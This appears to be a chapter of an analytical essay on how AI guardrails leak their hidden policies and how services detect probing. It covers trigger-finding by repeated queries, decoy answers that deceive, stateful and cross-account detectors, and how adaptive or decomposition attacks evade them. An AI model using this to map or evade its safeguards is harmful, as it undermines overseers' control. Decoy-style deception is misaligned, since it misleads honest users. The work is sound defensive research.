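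The auditor refuses only when c is 5 and the other two are lower, so the refusal reveals exactly what it was meant to hide. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which a refusal reveals everyone's value. If three numbers add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to state the largest, all three must be 5, because only then would the largest number reveal an individual value.

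A simulatable auditor avoids the leak by deciding whether to answer without looking at the private data, using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given. After disclosing max(a, b, c), it always refuses max(a, b), because for some possible bonuses an answer would reveal c. The asker could have predicted this refusal, so it gives away no information. However, the auditor refuses needlessly whenever a or b is 5.

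Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that such an auditor can handle questions about maximums. For sums, they used a looser definition of privacy that lets the asker's beliefs about a value shift slightly. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) later proposed a method for databases that answer several types of question, including sums, maximums and minimums.

A guardrail that reads a model's hidden draft can leak information in the same way as the original auditor. Suppose a company's chatbot can read internal files, and its guardrail removes any mention of a planned office closure. An employee asks about each office in turn. The chatbot reports no changes in Paris, but the guardrail cuts the answer about Oslo. The employee can now guess that Oslo is closing. A simulatable guardrail would have to withhold the plans for every office, including Paris.

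No guardrail that reacts to hidden output can fully meet this standard. For some prompt, it must pass one possible draft and edit another. The user hasn't seen the draft, so they can't predict which will happen, and they learn something about the draft from the result. To make the result predictable, the guardrail would have to treat both drafts the same way, either editing the harmless one or passing the harmful one, and it would then no longer be reacting to the output.

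A guardrail can meet the standard if it checks only the prompt and follows a published rule. Yuan and colleagues give "never answer virology requests" as an example of an overly conservative rule. Anyone could predict a refusal under that rule, so the refusal would reveal nothing about the hidden draft. However, the rule would also block virology questions from biology students.

The rule has to be public because simulatable auditing protects the data but not the rules. In the bonus example, the asker knows how the auditor decides. Someone probing a guardrail doesn't know its secret policy, so they can't reliably predict its decisions. If the provider publishes the policy, probing can no longer leak it. A provider can publish broad rules, but it can't publish a list of classifier mistakes it doesn't know about.

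### Random edits and changing rules

Repeating a request soon exposes a trigger, even if the guardrail skips some edits at random to confuse the prober. If a trigger escapes editing 20% of the time, it escapes five times in a row with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so five attempts expose it with probability 0.9997. Each escape is also a safety failure because it delivers the forbidden content, and this happens on average once in five attempts.

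The guardrail can avoid these failures if its random errors only remove too much, as in the randomised response described earlier for harmful knowledge. Suppose it masks every trigger and also masks each harmless word 20% of the time. A prober who submits the same 1,000-word passage five times can expect fewer than one harmless word to be masked all five times. Finding the trigger then takes about five queries instead of one, while honest users lose a fifth of their words.

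Making the random choices once per text has the same weakness as saving rewrites, because the prober can change a few harmless words to get new choices. Also, if the guardrail sometimes let triggers through, a text that got through once would get through every time.

Alongside monitoring, Yao and colleagues suggest withholding or obscuring responses to suspicious queries and changing the policy over time, but they tested none of these against their copying method. Obscured responses have had mixed success against attempts to copy a model's general abilities. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that alter answers to make them worse training material. One, called ADS, worked against a copying method that generates its own follow-up queries but had little effect on two other methods. DOGe gave similarly mixed results, and Trace Rewriting weakened the copies more consistently, but only modestly.

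Changing the rules makes a prober's findings out of date, but slowly. If a provider replaced 10% of its rules every month, 53% of the original rules would still apply after six months. Rechecking an old list is also much easier than compiling one. A prober could test a list of 500 words with a single query if the guardrail masks words.

The provider can't change its most important rules just to confuse people. Instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous, so the changes would have to affect borderline content. Honest users would then find the guardrail editing sentences it had accepted a month earlier. Correcting a classifier's mistakes is a better reason for an update, because it removes misses an attacker may have found.

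### Decoy answers

A decoy answer looks like the forbidden content but is useless. Security engineers do something similar with honeypots, fake computer systems that attract intruders and waste their time. A decoy makes the prober believe the guardrail accepted a request when it didn't, so any map or surrogate built from the responses will contain errors.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that sends a decoy whenever a model refuses. One helper model writes the decoy from a short summary of the request. Another judges whether the decoy looks harmful and sends it back for revision if it doesn't.

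The researchers ran four automated attacks against six models, using four collections of harmful requests. Decoys reduced the attacks' average success rate by 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. In the best case, an attack's success rate fell from 94% to zero. The most persistent attack was harder to stop, and in one case its success rate fell only from 97% to 78%.

Decoys would probably work less well against a careful attacker than they did in the tests. The test attacks stop as soon as they seem to have succeeded, but a person could keep going or check the answer. By default, one model, GPT-4.1-mini, also wrote the decoys, checked them and judged whether the attack had succeeded. When GPT-5 did the checking, 89% of decoys eventually passed, but the model writing them could revise them using GPT-5's comments, which a real attacker's judge would not provide.

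Zhao and colleagues report that decoys had no effect on usefulness, which they measured with a test of following ordinary instructions. They did not measure the effect on people whose harmless requests the model refuses by mistake. In the earlier example, about 11 in 12 edits were to harmless messages, so a service that replaced those edits with decoys would mostly deceive honest users. A nurse who asked about a dangerous dose might believe the decoy instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

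*HoneyTrap* (2026) extends the deception over a whole conversation, using four AI agents that work together to keep an attacker occupied. It reports fewer successful attacks and no loss of quality in ordinary conversations. The tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A decoy system can catch legitimate users as well as attackers. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a router that sends suspicious requests to a separate decoy model. The router initially diverted 30% of legitimate security research, and retraining reduced this to 3.3%. In a larger test, where about half the requests were attacks, 18% of the requests it flagged were harmless. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of flagged requests would probably be harmless there.

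How much a diverted user loses depends on the decoy. One version of Jin's decoy agreed with the real model on 92.9% of harmless requests. A less resource-intensive version agreed on only 7.6% when it put false bait in every reply, but on 88.9% when it used bait only for requests that looked like attacks.

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys only as a fallback. The researchers train a model to prefer a useless answer to a usable dangerous one but penalise both, so the model should still refuse openly unless an attack has already got past its refusals. In most settings, the training also made attacks succeed less often. This approach wouldn't hide much of the policy, because the refusals remain visible. The researchers warn that encouraging models to fool automated judges raises unresolved safety concerns, including possible misbehaviour in other areas.

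Replacing refusals with decoys conflicts with the honesty rules that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their models. As with silent editing, users who learn of the practice have reason to doubt the service's genuine answers. Probers will be suspicious too, and a decoy they recognise reveals as much as a refusal.

### Comparing the designs

The judgements about leakage in this table are based mainly on calculation and argument, because the published tests measured other things. A service can combine several of the designs.

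| Design | Policy leakage | Usefulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check output before display | Hides drafts, but not edits to text the user supplied | Slower replies | No cost |
| Strip labels and original text | Removes extra clues | Little cost, unless users needed the category | No cost if the service still marks its edits |
| Cut a whole passage | Only a little lower than with masking | Loses harmless text | Good if the service marks the cut |
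| Write a new safe answer | Hides the trigger's wording, but not which details are missing | High in OpenAI's tests | Good if the answer mentions what it omits, though this reveals more |
| Rewrite everything | Hides whether the guardrail acted, until the prober repeats the test | Damages text that needed no change | A general notice helps, but doesn't identify omissions |
| Judge prompts by a public rule | None beyond the published rule | Refuses many harmless requests | High |
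| Edit at random | A few repeats recover most of the information | Loses harmless text or lets harmful text through | Hard to explain to users |
| Change the rules | Old findings expire slowly | Users can't rely on past decisions | Good if the service announces changes |
| Send decoys | Misleads the prober until they recognise the decoys | Can harm people whose requests were harmless | Poor |

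## How can a service detect and slow down probing?

A patient prober can learn something from a service's edits, however they are designed. The service can also look for the probing itself, because someone mapping its policy sends queries that few other people would send.

A prober who searches for triggers by halving a passage reuses part of each query in the next, so many queries are near-duplicates. The guardrail also acts on them unusually often. An efficient prober who gets only yes-or-no answers picks queries that the guardrail is about equally likely to act on or leave alone, so it acts on about half of them. If it acts on 1% of an ordinary user's messages, independently of one another, the chance that it acts on at least 10 out of 20 is about one in 600 trillion. As the search narrows, the accepted and rejected texts become more alike, and the queries cluster near the decision boundary,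 on both sides.

Real messages aren't independent, though. Someone whose harmless request sets off the guardrail may change a word or two and try again, and the new version may fail for the same reason. A guardrail's mistakes can therefore make an honest user look like a prober.

Edits also leave a detector with fewer queries to examine. In the earlier example, finding five triggers took up to 50 queries against a guardrail that refused, but only one against a guardrail that masked, and no detector can find a pattern in one query. Detection is more useful when a masking guardrail has a long word list, because testing a vocabulary of 100,000 words still takes 100 very odd passages, which a service could notice.

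### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A stateful detector compares each new query with a record of past ones. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The detector reduces the query to a set of features and finds the most similar queries in its store. If the match is too close, it rejects the query or bans the account.

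A service can store past queries separately for each account or together for all accounts. Separate stores can miss a prober who uses several accounts. A shared store can catch that prober, but it also produces more chance matches between unrelated queries. If two unrelated queries match with a probability of one in a billion, a new query has a 0.0001% chance of matching something in a store of 1,000 queries and a 0.1% chance in a store of a million.

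*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that keeps a separate record for each client to catch people copying an image classifier. For each new image, the program measures the distance to the most similar earlier image that the classifier put in the same class. Among honest clients, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Queries from a copying program tend to bunch at certain distances. PRADA scores how well the distances fit a bell curve, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The table shows how it did against three copying methods on handwritten digits and four on road signs.

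| Images | Threshold | False alarms | Queries sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 120, 130 and 5,560 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 430, 550 and 5,020, with one method missed |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430, 480 and 5,020, with one method missed |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430, 440, 440 and 5,020 |

The last row leaves out a test in which honest clients imitated a self-driving car by repeatedly photographing the same sign as they approached it. PRADA raised many false alarms on those photographs at that threshold.

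The false-alarm rates also understate how likely an honest client is to be flagged, because they are per batch of 50 queries and each simulated client sent 120 batches. If false alarms at the 0.6% setting were spread evenly across clients, about half of the honest clients would set off at least one.

PRADA would be a poor fit for a guardrail. It tests nothing until it has received at least 100 queries, enough for a prober to have found the five triggers twice. *D-ADD* (2025) also found it insensitive to more general kinds of model copying. PRADA can still slow a prober down, since Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading it would take 4 to 11 times as many queries.

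*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a shared store to protect image classifiers from people searching for tiny changes that make the classifier mislabel a picture. It rounds off the pixel values, so that the smallest changes disappear, and scrambles each short run of pixels into a code that is hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint and flags the picture if more than 25 match those of any earlier picture, from any account.

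In the main tests, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign images. Detection usually took two to seven queries, though one slow-moving attack took up to 48. When Blacklight rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An older detector, which reset its store after each alarm, flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries on small colour photographs, and attackers who persisted succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

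Those results are for attackers who either ignored Blacklight or tried the countermeasures its developers had thought of. Feng and colleagues later showed that attackers who adapted to four stateful detectors, including Blacklight, could raise their success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

Making a detector stricter can catch more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching codes to 15, detection of one attack that made larger changes rose from 75% to 100%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 0.74%. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse this trade-off mathematically and derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of detectors.

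The low false-alarm rate probably wouldn't carry over to text. Two people rarely submit almost identical photographs, but a whole class may ask a chatbot about the same homework question. A detector for a text guardrail could reduce false alarms by counting only near-duplicates that set off the guardrail, but it would still flag some honest users who reword a rejected request.

### Watching for patterns across accounts

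Companies that run chatbots look beyond single messages. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 mentions automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives more detail, but it is about people copying a model's abilities rather than its guardrail. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

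That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The accounts stood out when Anthropic compared them. Tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt came from hundreds of accounts, and some accounts shared payment methods and sent their queries at synchronized times. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its detection tools and can't know how many campaigns the tools missed.

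Someone probing a guardrail would be harder to spot than these campaigns, because mapping a policy takes much less traffic. Yao and colleagues spent less than $85 in ChatGPT fees on their entire copying run.

Researchers have built similar monitors to catch people who split a harmful task across many requests. *Magnet* (2026) argues that a service should track what each user has got it to produce over time, because each session may look harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for harmful clusters across separate conversations, and found that attackers could still often get past it.

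Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how well such a monitor could do if the attacker's accounts had nothing visible in common. They gave an imaginary monitor unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of every request. It still couldn't know who would combine the answers. If honest users also send their requests from new accounts, and the attacker makes only one attempt, the lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is

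1 − B/D,

where B is the number of matching honest requests the monitor can afford to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one of their examples, 91 harmful tasks required 365 separate answers, and one honest user wanted each of those answers too. Stopping every task meant blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. If the monitor could block only 1% of them, B would be 3.65 and the attacker would succeed 96% of the time.

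Retries help the attacker further, because the attacker learns from each decision whether the request succeeded, but the service never finds out whether it blocked the right person. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity checks, or a way to make new accounts harder or more expensive to open. The same should apply to a prober who divides a search among several accounts, although they didn't test that case.

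### Most flags are wrong

If probers are rare, even an excellent detector flags more honest people than probers. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are probers, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 probers and about 1,000 honest users.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probers | 100 | 95 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

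Only 95 of about 1,095 flags are correct, or 8.7%. Catching every prober would raise that to only 9.1%, or 100 of 1,100. To make half the flags correct, the service would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, or one honest user in 10,500.

If the 0.1% is a daily rate and the detector flags different honest users each day, it will flag about 30,000 of them in a month.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a small classifier trained to read a language model's internal activity as it works. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. At the full 5%, with one session for each of the million users, the classifier would flag about 50,000 honest people and 93 probers. It looks for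 help with hacking and not for probing, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is clearly a demanding assumption.

A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 90 probers and one honest user would remain flagged. But a nurse whose questions about doses keep setting off the guardrail could easily fail both checks. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the honest users that the first had flagged, 200 of them would remain alongside the 90 probers, and fewer than a third of the flags would be right.

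### What should happen to a flagged account?

Because flags are this unreliable, the service should judge a response to a flag mainly by how it affects the honest majority. The next table is for a hypothetical user who is wrongly flagged and sends 200 messages a month, two of which the guardrail edits.

| Response | Monthly cost to the honest user | Effect on a prober |
|---|---|---|
| Delay each reply by ten seconds | 33 minutes of waiting | Adds eight minutes to a 50-query search |
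| Refuse instead of editing | Two refusals in place of two edited answers | Cuts most responses to one bit or less |
| Have a person review the account | Loss of privacy | May confirm the probing |
| Suspend the account | All 200 messages | Ends the search, unless the prober has another account |

Switching from edits to plain refusals looks like the best first step. It removes most of the extra information that edits provide, and the typical honest user would hardly notice. The switch would more seriously affect people whose work resembles what the guardrail forbids. If the guardrail edited 30% of the nurse's messages, the switch would turn 60 edited answers a month into refusals. The service could soften this by telling the nurse about the change and offering a way to contest it.

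The prober keeps whatever they learned before the switch. Someone who had tested 10,000 of the 100,000 words by then would need thousands of yes-or-no queries for the rest.

A limit on guardrail actions works better than a general delay. If an account could set off the guardrail only ten times a day, the typical user would never reach the limit. If half of a prober's queries set off the guardrail, a prober with one account would need three days for a 50-query search and about 500 days for one of 10,000 queries.

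Human review is slow, but a reviewer can tell a nurse from a prober when the conversation shows what the person wants. Reviewing the 1,095 flags at ten minutes each would take about 183 hours. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes this kind of review for users who may be planning violence and explains that automated systems can miss intent and nuance.

When a flag is wrong, suspending the account harms an honest user the most, and rejecting only the suspicious queries does much less harm. Li and colleagues decided against bans for Blacklight for this reason, and because attackers with enough resources can continue from other accounts.

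However, companies do suspend people. OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds certain thresholds. After human review and warnings, it can cut off one person if the developer has given each end user a separate identifier. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access, so one prober could shut out everyone who uses the same app. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which concerns risky biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5, the company can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

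Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans of every kind. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

These figures leave the share of mistaken bans very uncertain. The overturned bans are 0.4% of the total, but only about 3% of the banned accounts appealed, and about 11% of the appeals succeeded. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often, 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Few of the bans may have been for probing, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds, such as opening an account from an unsupported location.

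### Queries that no monitor can recognise

There may also be a mathematical limit to how well monitoring can work. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved that someone can learn some secret rules by querying them while an observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing useful. The proof assumes that a certain puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe.

In the puzzle, called learning parity with noise, a secret selects some positions in a string of zeros and ones. Each example is a random string with a label, "even" or "odd", for the number of ones in the selected positions. If the secret selects positions 1 and 3, the correct label for 1011 is "even", because both positions hold ones. Ordinary algebra would reveal the secret if every label were correct, but some are wrong, and cryptographers assume that no fast method can find the secret despite these errors.

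Canetti and Karchmer constructed learners whose queries and answers look like random examples to any observer with realistic computing power. An observer who could tell the difference could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be too hard for that much computing power. The learners can handle decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, as long as the tree isn't too large.

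*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) applies this to monitors that try to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries. If the assumption about the puzzle holds and the model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient monitor of this kind can reliably stop copying without also interfering with honest clients.

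Monitoring a chatbot may still work despite this. The queries in the original proof resemble random strings of bits, which would be conspicuous if a user typed them into a chatbot. The later paper allows other kinds of input but still requires the features to vary independently, which words in a sentence don't. Also, nobody has shown that a neural guardrail is equivalent to a small decision tree.

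The theorem also covers only what a monitor can infer from the queries. A service can still charge for each query, limit how many an account may send, or notice that 100 accounts share a credit card. But the theorem does mean that a developer can't promise a monitor will recognise every possible way of probing just because it caught all the known ones.

### Researchers who probe in good faith

Most of these detectors would flag the researchers who mapped China's online filters, and they should, because the researchers were probing. But bans can cut such research short, as they did on Douyin.

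In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension.

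Companies also offer special access to people they approve. OpenAI lets eligible biology researchers at approved organisations apply to its Trusted Access programme. Anyone whose harmless or authorised request is repeatedly blocked can send the details to OpenAI's support staff. Special-access programmes need their own checks because fraudsters apply too. Anthropic has tightened verification for security-research, educational and start-up accounts, which it describes as the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

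Approved access suits a biologist who needs answers that the guardrail would otherwise withhold, but it is less suitable for an auditor. A company can turn down a critic, and a Chinese search engine would be unlikely to approve a study of its own censorship. An account with extra permissions may also behave differently from an ordinary one, so it can't show what the guardrail does to ordinary users' text. A researcher studying that needs an account with the usual guardrail and an exemption from automatic suspension.
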